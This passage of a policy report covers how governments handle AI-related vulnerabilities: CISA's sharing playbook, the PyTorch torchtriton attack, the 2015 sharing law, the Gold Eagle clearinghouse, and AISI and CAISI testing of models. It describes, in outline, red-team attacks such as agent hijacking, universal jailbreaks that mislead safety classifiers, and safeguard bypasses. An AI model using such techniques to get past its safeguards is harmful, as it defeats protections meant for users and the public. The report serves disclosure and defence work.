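The partner also chooses who else may see the information by giving it a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which is maintained by FIRST, the association of response teams.

| Label | Who may see the information |
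|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who receive it directly |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels are a convention, not a legal obligation, but a recipient who ignores them will soon stop receiving information. A strict label also limits whom CISA can warn. If a company marks a safeguard bypass TLP:RED, CISA can't alert other companies whose chatbots have the same weakness until the sender agrees to a looser label.

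After a submission arrives, the process runs roughly like this:

1. CISA's analysts assess the information and try to validate it.
2. They combine it with what they have from other sources, which may show that the problem is more widespread than the sender knew.
3. They pass it to partners who can help, as far as the label allows.
4. CISA and its partners act on it, for instance by warning affected organisations, sharing ways to detect the attack or disrupting the attacker's infrastructure.
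5. CISA publishes an alert or advisory if a wider audience needs one.

A vulnerability that needs a fix goes into coordinated disclosure. CISA's main tool for that is VINCE, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, so a report sent under the playbook can end up on the same platform as one sent through FLARE-AI. The sender can't require CISA to take any of these steps, because CISA describes only what it may do and sets no deadline for responding.

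### A malicious package posing as part of PyTorch

One of the playbook's case studies covers a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, an open-source library that many developers use to build and train models. The attack predates the playbook, but it is a good example of the kind of incident the checklist is suited to reporting.

PyTorch's developers release a test version every night. Anyone who installed the Linux version with pip, Python's standard installer, also got several smaller packages that PyTorch needs. The developers kept one of these, torchtriton, on their own server. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index of Python software, and pip installed the public copy instead. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the nightly version this way also got the attacker's program. It collected system details, login keys and files from the user's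 home folder, and sent them out disguised as the lookups that computers make to find websites.

PyTorch's developers learned of the package on 30 December. They removed the dependency, renamed it, and registered the old name on PyPI so that nobody else could use it. The stable version was safe, but they told people who had installed the nightly version that week to uninstall it.

Suppose the developers had filled in the checklist that evening. They could have described the incident in two sentences and listed the affected systems as Linux machines with the nightly version from those dates. Their technical evidence would have been the package's name, a fingerprint of the malicious file and the internet domain that received the stolen data. They might have chosen TLP:AMBER for a few hours while they removed the package, then TLP:CLEAR once they had warned users.

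Cloud providers and security firms in the collaborative could then search their records for the domain and find machines that had contacted it, including some whose owners had never read PyTorch's announcement. The developers couldn't do this alone. CISA could warn the owners, and an AI company among them would know to replace its stolen keys before someone used them to reach its models or training data.

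All of this works because a computer can search for each piece of evidence, and uninstalling a file fixes the problem. None of it depends on how the model behaves. The playbook's case about Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, is just as conventional. A misconfigured server let a stranger register an account and reach the company's source code.

A prompt injection against an email assistant is harder to share usefully, because an attacker can reword the hidden text so that a search for the old wording finds nothing. The partner would help others more by describing the method, the products it worked on and its success rate on each. The other partners would then have to run their own tests, which takes more effort than searching a log.

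### What the 2015 law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses company lawyers' worries about the consequences of telling the government or a competitor about an attack. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains the main protections. Nobody can obtain the shared information through a freedom-of-information request, and regulators can't use it against the company. The law also shields the company from lawsuits over sharing the information if it uses channels that the Department of Homeland Security has designated, so a company should check that the address it uses qualifies. Companies that share threat information with each other are also protected from antitrust claims.

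These protections cover only cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, and only when a company shares them for a cybersecurity purpose. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, and the law's examples include security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. The company must also remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, which is harder when sharing a month of chatbot conversations than when sharing a domain name.

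Congress wrote these definitions for ordinary computer systems. Whether a flaw in a model meets them depends on the flaw.

| Information | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Package name and domain from the PyTorch attack | Yes | They identify malicious software and where it sent the data |
| Hidden text that makes an assistant leak email | Very probably | It is a way of defeating protections on private data |
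| A filter that blocks that text | Very probably, as a defensive measure | It prevents a known attack |
| A safeguard bypass that produces instructions for a weapon | Doubtful | The safeguard doesn't protect anyone's data or system |
| A hiring model that marks down women | No | There is no attack and no security control |

Safeguard bypasses are again hard to classify under the law, which defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A chatbot's refusals protect none of these. The law also excludes actions that only violate a consumer service's terms, and a company could easily describe a jailbreak that way.

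However, the list of indicators ends with a general category for other attributes of a cybersecurity threat. If criminals use a bypass to get a model to write malware, the bypass is part of how they attack, and a company could reasonably share it as an indicator. That reading doesn't cover bypasses that help with weapons or drugs, although their wording may be identical.

A company may still share information that the law doesn't cover, but it does so without this protection, and a cautious legal department may decide to wait. This matters most for sharing among competitors. The eight companies affected by the April 2025 bypasses would have had good reason to talk to each other but couldn't be sure that the antitrust protection applied.

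The Congressional Research Service points out that the government's cyber information-sharing law doesn't specifically address AI, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report from the US Government Accountability Office, several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. They also said that uncertainty about liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools.

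### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress gave the law a ten-year life and then failed to agree on a long renewal. Bureaucracy Times gives the dates.

| Period | Status of the 2015 law |
|---|---|
| To 30 September 2025 | In force under the original ten-year term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| To the end of January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
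| To the end of September 2026 | In force under another extension |
| To 11 December 2026 | In force under September's stopgap funding bill |

Companies may keep sharing during a lapse, but the protections don't apply to anything new they share. The damage so far seems small. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange threat data, said in October that he hadn't seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension. But most companies probably expected Congress to renew the law each time, so the two lapses are weak evidence of what would happen if the law expired permanently.

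The House passed its version of the annual defence bill on 22 July, with a section that would extend the law through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the section would also add a definition of AI and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the section in the final bill.

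Even if Congress defined AI, settling the question about model flaws would still require it to say whether a model's safeguards count as security controls, or whether a way around them counts as a vulnerability. It could probably do so by adding one sentence to the definition of a cyber threat indicator.

The obstacle in the Senate is a dispute over speech that has little to do with AI. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, insists that any long-term renewal of the law must bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people post. Senators Gary Peters and Mike Rounds prefer a ten-year extension with nothing attached. The Senate's own defence bill also stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46.

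As of 5 December, Congress had not passed another extension. Two days earlier, Senate majority leader John Thune began the process for a single large bill that would fund the government and might also carry the defence bill. He said negotiations were continuing and the text would have to come out that weekend (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). The White House budget office is planning for stopgap funding until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

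Three outcomes are plausible. If the final defence bill keeps the House's section, the law will run until 2035. If Congress passes only stopgap funding, that bill may extend the law for a few more months, since September's extension also came in a stopgap, and Congress would have the same argument again in the spring. If neither bill extends the law, its protections will lapse for a third time.

### What became of the playbook

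CISA published the playbook six days before the change of administration, and the agency has since lost about a third of its staff. The Daily Herald attributes the layoffs to President Trump's anger over CISA's past warnings about foreign propaganda and to the White House's general push to cut government payrolls. That figure doesn't show how many people still work on the collaborative, or on AI within it. But every step after a submission arrives depends on analysts, and validating an AI report takes them longer than validating a malicious domain.

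There seems to be no public record of anyone using the checklist for a real case, and no revised edition, though CISA had asked partners for feedback to help improve it. The lack of public cases does not prove that the checklist has gone unused, because the law keeps submissions out of freedom-of-information releases and a partner that chose a strict label would expect confidentiality. CISA could still publish the number of AI-related submissions it received in a year without revealing anything else about them.

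Other bodies have taken up parts of the same work. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks, hospitals and power companies already use such centres, usually run by the industry, to warn each other about attacks. The Department of Homeland Security was to lead the AI centre, together with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the White House's national cyber director, and share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The plan also called for federal agencies to tell companies about the AI vulnerabilities they know of, using existing channels where possible.

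The department doesn't seem to have opened the centre yet. In 2026 the government focused on Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI helps to find, which doesn't help a company whose own model is vulnerable. In July, CISA also set up a framework of advisory councils for critical infrastructure (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). The councils may help companies and officials discuss AI risks, but they are poorly suited to receiving details of a working attack.

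CISA's standing on AI inside the government is also uncertain. The White House has an AI task force that doesn't include the agency, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. Their concern is reasonable, since CISA already has the contacts, reporting channels and a playbook for this purpose. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that on 12 November a US AI task force, apparently the same one, discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

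Some in Congress want to rebuild CISA's expertise. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes one of four bills introduced in November, the BRIDGE AI Act, which would let the agency bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies for a trial period. A few such specialists could make a real difference to the playbook, because CISA needs people who can tell whether a reported attack on a model works.

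## Gold Eagle: the US clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found with AI

Gold Eagle is a US government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI systems find. It opened in July 2026 under the Treasury to sort reports of these vulnerabilities and get the most dangerous ones fixed. Most of the vulnerabilities are ordinary bugs in ordinary programs, like the image-file bug in the photo viewer. Gold Eagle also affects the handling of flaws in AI systems, because the reports it selects go to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses for reports about chatbots. The same analysts have to divide their time between the two kinds of report.

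### Does it accept flaws in AI systems?

The executive order that created the clearinghouse covers only "software vulnerabilities". A bug in TensorFlow or another machine-learning library should therefore qualify if an AI model finds it. A safeguard bypass probably doesn't qualify, since the order provides for patches as the remedy. The government's public descriptions of Gold Eagle don't mention flaws in a model's behaviour.

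The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the clearinghouse more broadly than the order does, as a place for information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", which readers could take to include jailbreaks.

People who find flaws in AI models can report them through VINCE instead of Gold Eagle. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* lists AI among the technologies the agency handles. According to an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, CISA also advises finders to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure". A safeguard bypass doesn't fit that description well, but VINCE is still a better place to report one than Gold Eagle, either directly or through FLARE-AI.

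### Why the government built it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, called this "the Mythos moment" and said it had sped up discussions about regulating AI, according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*. Anthropic gave a group of companies early access under the name Project Glasswing, and they reportedly found 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in a month. TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* adds that some had gone unnoticed for decades. Epoch AI found that the number of serious CVE records had also jumped by July.

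The numbers kept growing after Gold Eagle opened. In mid-October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports the results:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate bugs | 2,300 |
| Bugs that OpenAI reproduced | 1,700 |
| Working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control | 948 |
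| Cost of the whole search | About $1.2 million |

That is roughly $1,300 per exploit. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for one exploit of this type. A prize isn't the same as a cost, but the gap suggests that the work has become much cheaper. During the ten days of OpenAI's scan, other contributors patched more than 100 kernel bugs of this type and publicly discussed about 300 more.

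Writing and installing fixes takes longer. Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported a kernel bug, CVE-2026-98432, that could let a remote attacker take over some Linux servers. The kernel's developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but on 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which distribute Linux to many organisations, still listed their own versions as vulnerable. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection the attack needs, and saw signs that someone was already looking for them.

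### What the order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that volunteered to take part. The clearinghouse has three tasks:

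- It coordinates scanning for software vulnerabilities and "deconflicts" it, which means keeping participants from searching the same code twice.
- It discovers vulnerabilities and validates them.
- It coordinates and prioritises the repair of vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches.

The deadline was 2 July, and the White House announced the launch on 14 July. Several bodies share the work.

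| Body | Role under the order | Known role since the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Forms the clearinghouse | Houses and leads it |
| CISA | Advises the Treasury | Helps to run it and opens disclosure cases from its reports |
| Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department | Advises the Treasury through the director of the NSA | Supports it, and sponsors the institute that runs VINCE |
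| NSA | Speaks for the Department of War | None that the government has announced |
| National cyber director | Advises the Treasury | Presented the scheme to the press |
| CERT/CC's parent institute | None | Helped to build the intake platform and operates VINCE |

The NSA's inclusion in the order may worry finders, because the agency also uses vulnerabilities to spy. CISA exempts reports made to its disclosure programme from the equities process, but it published that exemption before Gold Eagle existed.

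The White House (2026) said at the launch that open-source partners and infrastructure companies had helped build the system, but it didn't name them. Anthropic has said it would take part. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, officials also planned to use Mythos to search for vulnerabilities. A month earlier, the administration had forced Anthropic to take Mythos offline over security worries.

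### A report's path through Gold Eagle

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to check an open-source image library that its mobile app depends on, and the model lists 40 possible bugs. The bank decides to send the list to the government.

Accounts differ on where the bank should send its list. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July that VINCE was the core of Gold Eagle and that anyone could report through it. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE. CISA's August announcement fits the law firm's version, since it called Gold Eagle an additional source of reports for VINCE. The bank would therefore use Gold Eagle, while a researcher who found one bug by hand would still use VINCE.

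CISA says that Gold Eagle supports the next step, validation, but doesn't seem to have published the method. In its Linux scan, OpenAI reproduced about three-quarters of its candidates. If the bank's list is similar, about 30 of the 40 bugs are real.

Some of those 30 will already be known, because another company may have scanned the same library a week earlier and described the same bug in different words. Bean (2026), who leads a team at Idaho National Laboratory that supports CISA's disclosure work, describes the manual check for duplicates in *Insights into the CVD Process*. Before opening a case, staff look for an existing CVE identifier and search old cases and publications. Gold Eagle presumably automates much of that search. If it finds 12 duplicates, 18 new bugs remain.

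The government hasn't explained how Gold Eagle ranks vulnerabilities. K&L Gates notes that CERT/CC and CISA already share a method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, so Gold Eagle may well use it. An analyst answers questions such as whether attackers are already exploiting the bug and whether they could automate the attack, and the answers determine a level of urgency instead of a numerical score. This should work better than CVSS for a long list of bugs found with AI, where hundreds could have nearly the same score.

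Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). If five of the bank's 18 bugs qualify, an analyst puts the bank in touch with the library's maintainers, who write the patches. It isn't clear what happens to the other 13, so the bank would be wise to send those to the maintainers itself.

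Publication then follows the usual rules. CISA tries to give users time to install a patch before it issues a CVE record and an advisory. Like CERT/CC, it may publish after 45 days if a developer doesn't respond, even if there is no patch. This deadline could be hard on volunteer developers who already have dozens of AI-generated reports waiting.

The last part of this route is changing. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA was to launch its own platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September. After 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must submit it there, while CERT/CC keeps the older VINCE. At the end of November the form still described VINCE-NT as "launching soon", so the move may be late. Because FLARE-AI delivers its reports to CERT/CC through VINCE, a finder who wants CISA to handle an AI flaw such as a prompt injection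 may have to report it a second time.

### Would it help maintainers?

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some say that AI-generated reports have overwhelmed them. In August, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, made a good case to Cybersecurity Dive for Gold Eagle. She said a clearinghouse could check findings before maintainers see them, merge duplicates and send fixes to everyone affected. If the government did this well, it would "convert AI noise into defensive signal", she said.

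It would work only for reports that pass through the clearinghouse. Moussouris expects researchers around the world to keep scanning whatever they like and writing directly to maintainers. She thinks the government could more realistically stop its own agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security company Chainguard, called the worry about validation "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. OpenAI's scan supports his view, since the company reproduced most of the findings itself. But volunteer maintainers also get reports from people who paste a chatbot's answer into an email. These people have the least reason to go through a government platform first, and their reports most need filtering.

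The experts were more hopeful about patches. The government knows which industries spies and criminals are attacking, so it can tell developers what to fix first. It can also advise a water company that can't install a patch on other ways to reduce the risk. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, made a similar point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, saying that local governments often lack the resources to find vulnerabilities themselves. The Linux bug suggests that Gold Eagle could do the most good by helping with patches, because the fix existed for weeks before many users could install it.

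### Duplicating the industry's schemes

Companies had started similar projects before Gold Eagle opened. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites with support from companies including Anthropic and Microsoft. Chainguard set up Athena with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat have launched Lightwell. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that there was "no need for the government to step in".

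CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private schemes and doesn't replace them. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hopes the projects can work together, with a flowchart showing whom to tell and in what order, but nobody seems to have published one. Akrites, Athena and much of Gold Eagle concentrate on open-source software, so they overlap. Unless the schemes compare their lists, each of them could report the same bug to a maintainer.

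The case for a government scheme is stronger outside open source, among power companies, hospitals and small utilities that don't belong to an industry coalition. Stamos agrees that someone should warn them about vulnerabilities, but says that Congress gave that job to CISA and that the administration should rebuild the agency.

### The Treasury's role

Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which partly explains why the Treasury is in charge. Moussouris objected that vulnerability coordination depends on trust. Researchers and software makers have known CERT/CC for decades and have working relationships with CISA, but not with the Treasury.

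How much this matters depends on what the Treasury does. If it mainly brings in banks and leaves the casework to CERT/CC and CISA, finders will deal with people they already know. If its officials decide which bugs come first, their inexperience becomes a serious problem, and other industries may suspect that banks get priority. The government hasn't said who makes those decisions.

Banks may be cautious too. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that sending vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The main protection is the 2015 information-sharing law, but K&L Gates warns that it may not cover reports sent through a university's platform.

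### Staff and money

CERT/CC "is not currently funded with enough analysts to handle a program of this size", Moussouris said, and reports could wait for weeks or months. Funding is also uncertain. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury didn't specifically request funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year.

Paul Ruggiero, an editor at the institute, told Cybersecurity Dive that it would respond by using automation and AI in VINCE to analyse and rank reports before CERT/CC's staff see them. This should help with duplicates and obvious errors. It does less for the later stages that take up a coordinator's time, which are finding the right maintainer, settling disagreements and negotiating publication dates.

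Reports about AI models could be affected most, because they take longer to test and CERT/CC already turns down valid reports when it is short of time. If CERT/CC ranks all reports in one queue, a bypass that it considers low in severity will rarely rank above a bug that gives an attacker control of a server. That ranking would often be right for an individual report, but it could leave model flaws with no coordinator. Reserving some analysts for AI systems would prevent this, and CERT/CC's parent institute already has an AI security team that could supply them.

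### A store of unpatched vulnerabilities

A database of serious, unfixed bugs is valuable to criminals and foreign governments. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand projects and companies "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf warned TechTarget of the same danger.

K&L Gates gives the best argument on the other side. The institute that runs VINCE is a federally funded research centre, which must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. A software company can therefore report a bug there without revealing it to a rival. But the centre also owes its sponsor, the Department of War, full disclosure of its affairs, which may not suit every company that sends a report. Its independence from competitors also doesn't protect the reports from foreign intelligence services.

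VINCE already held unpatched bugs before 2026, but a clearinghouse that gathers thousands of them is a much more rewarding target for attackers. At the launch, a senior official told The Record that administrators were still creating a system to distribute vulnerabilities without leaks, though intake had already begun. FLARE-AI avoids most of this risk by not storing reports by default. Gold Eagle needs some record to recognise duplicates, but it could keep only the name of the program, the affected function and the type of bug, and delete working exploits once a maintainer has them.

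### Results since the launch

The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but no figures on its results seem to be public, including how many reports it has accepted, rejected or helped to fix. Moussouris urged officials in August to record a baseline at once, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Each month without a baseline makes a later comparison harder, because the number of AI-found bugs keeps changing.

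Some of the largest batches of findings may be bypassing Gold Eagle. OpenAI said that it was reporting its Linux findings to the kernel community and submitting patches, starting with the most critical. That is sensible, since the kernel's developers know the code and going through the Treasury would add little. Direct reporting also means that Gold Eagle's effect can't be judged from the general rise in fixed bugs.

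Faster patching has also caused problems. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, patches for AI-found vulnerabilities led to a string of outages in the autumn at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies. Cairncross left in November, and the administration chose Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, to succeed him. A person familiar with the change said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job.

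The article doesn't connect the outages to Gold Eagle, and the patches may have come straight from software companies. The outages still complicate the clearinghouse's third task. A bank may stop its own payments if it installs every urgent patch on the day it arrives, but testing each patch for a month gives attackers plenty of time. Gold Eagle could help by telling operators which patches can wait and which have already caused failures elsewhere.

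## The UK and US AI institutes: finding flaws and passing them to developers

Gold Eagle deals with bugs that AI finds in ordinary software. Two other government teams look for flaws in the AI models themselves: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff attack a company's model or its safeguards, often before release, and tell the company which attacks worked. They have the developer's consent and often its internal documents, while most people who find flaws see only what a customer sees.

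### Access by agreement

Both institutes get models through voluntary agreements. NIST, which houses the American institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It said the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Many other leading developers offered their models for testing in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank.

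*How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two reasons for AISI's work, which are to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. These aims can conflict over publication, because publishing helps people understand a risk, but a tester that hopes for early access to the next model has a reason to be discreet.

Neither institute seems to have published the terms on what it may disclose, so the best guide is what they have disclosed so far. By January 2026 AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. AISI reported several ways around Claude's safeguards. Its other results covered 22 anonymised models, on which 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours,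 or about 3.4%. Every model failed some of the time, but because the models weren't named, a business choosing between chatbots can't tell which failed least.

The two institutes also helped to analyse a public competition that the security company Gray Swan hosted. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models, and NIST reports that every model failed at least once. Even a highly resistant model would probably fail at least once in so many attempts. If participants spread their attempts evenly, each model faced about 19,000, and a model that resisted 4,999 of every 5,000 would have about a 98% chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.9998¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98).

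Some private testers are more open about their rules. Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to warn developers before it publishes a security vulnerability. A flaw counts as one only if most people agree it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and a feasible fix exists. Transluce treats most problems with a model's behaviour as a separate category. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum requires evaluators to publish a policy of this kind, but neither government institute seems to have one.

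### What the testers found in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the institutes. AISI and CAISI published short notices, including NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), that referred readers to the companies for details, so the main public account of the tests comes from the companies whose products the institutes tested.

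| System | Tester | Findings | Developer's response | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Two conventional vulnerabilities, combined with agent hijacking | Fixed | One business day |
| Biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | AISI | More than a dozen detailed reports | Changes to the product, enforcement and classifiers | Not published |
| Classifiers around Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | CAISI and AISI | Several universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, no total given | Patches and one redesign | Not published |

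ChatGPT Agent uses a computer on its user's behalf, including websites where the user has logged in. CAISI staff had early access, which helped them learn how the system was built, and they attacked the released version in July. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined these with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

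OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, probably because of the type of flaw. An attack that depends on several weaknesses fails once the developer removes one of them, and conventional bugs usually have established fixes. OpenAI didn't claim to have made the agent immune to hijacking.

An outside finder might have had much more trouble. Someone who noticed only the two bugs would have reported flaws that looked harmless, as they first did to CAISI's own experts. Even the full attack would barely have met the 50% success rate that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty now requires for prompt injections.

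AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. From May 2025, it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed, its internal policies, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. It also switched off account bans for the testers. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI attacked each strengthened version.

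Some of AISI's reports led OpenAI to fix products or correct how it enforced its policies. Others led it to retrain classifiers, the smaller AI systems that look for harmful requests and answers and block them. AISI also found configuration errors that let harmful material through without triggering moderation.

By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards much stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works for a wide range of harmful requests, now took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account before succeeding. This reasoning is fair for a lone attacker, but a patient group could spread its attempts over many accounts.

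Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. Testers could see the classifiers' scores and could practise on an unprotected model before attacking a protected one. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes inputs that misled the classifiers about what they were checking, and harmful requests in forms the classifiers failed to recognise. Anthropic patched the first kind and improved its detection of the second. One universal jailbreak revealed a class of weakness, and Anthropic rebuilt the safeguards' architecture instead of patching only that attack.

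The redesign is probably the most valuable result in either account. It required close contact between the teams, who spoke daily during critical periods, and few outside researchers could arrange that.

Both companies described the flaws only in outline, which is sensible when attackers could adapt the details. But they also left out facts that wouldn't help attackers. Anthropic didn't say how many reports it had received. Neither company published how long its safeguard fixes took or how often the attacks worked before and after the fixes. They also didn't say whether the institutes had warned other developers whose filters might share the weaknesses.

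### DeepSeek, which was not a partner

Eighteen days later CAISI published figures on the weaknesses of three named models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it had compared with four American models on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on that model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

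CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test its models, because the company publishes their weights, the files needed to run them. CAISI ran the models itself, as Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 in 2026, CAISI again used its own set-up on cloud computers, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's benchmark results to check for errors.

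NIST's announcement doesn't mention any warning to DeepSeek before publication, but CERT/CC had given DeepSeek 50 days' notice of the April 2025 bypasses and published its reply. One defence of CAISI's approach is that the jailbreaking technique was already common and DeepSeek couldn't update copies that people had downloaded. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, CAISI made the related point that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. In such cases, the model's users are the people who most need a warning.

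The politics make the comparison harder to trust. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, CAISI is to help American developers protect themselves and to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek report as one on "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". CAISI therefore reported to OpenAI confidentially but announced its findings on DeepSeek in a press release.

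The measurements may still be right, and a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss. But the 8% figure covers only one common technique. CAISI and AISI had found universal jailbreaks against American companies' safeguards in the same year, and nobody published comparable rates for those jailbreaks.

### The report that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government learned of a report of a safeguard bypass and responded by forcing two Anthropic models off the market. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and, for selected partners, Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one.

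On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

This disclosure went badly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The two accounts differ on who was being unhelpful, but even the official described only hours of discussion, whereas CERT/CC by default allows 45 days before it makes a vulnerability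 public.

The bypass was probably minor. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

AISI and the US government had also attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch, as part of thousands of hours of testing that included private firms and Anthropic's staff. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's technique was narrower, so it doesn't contradict that result, but Fable 5 was still subject to an order three days after its release.

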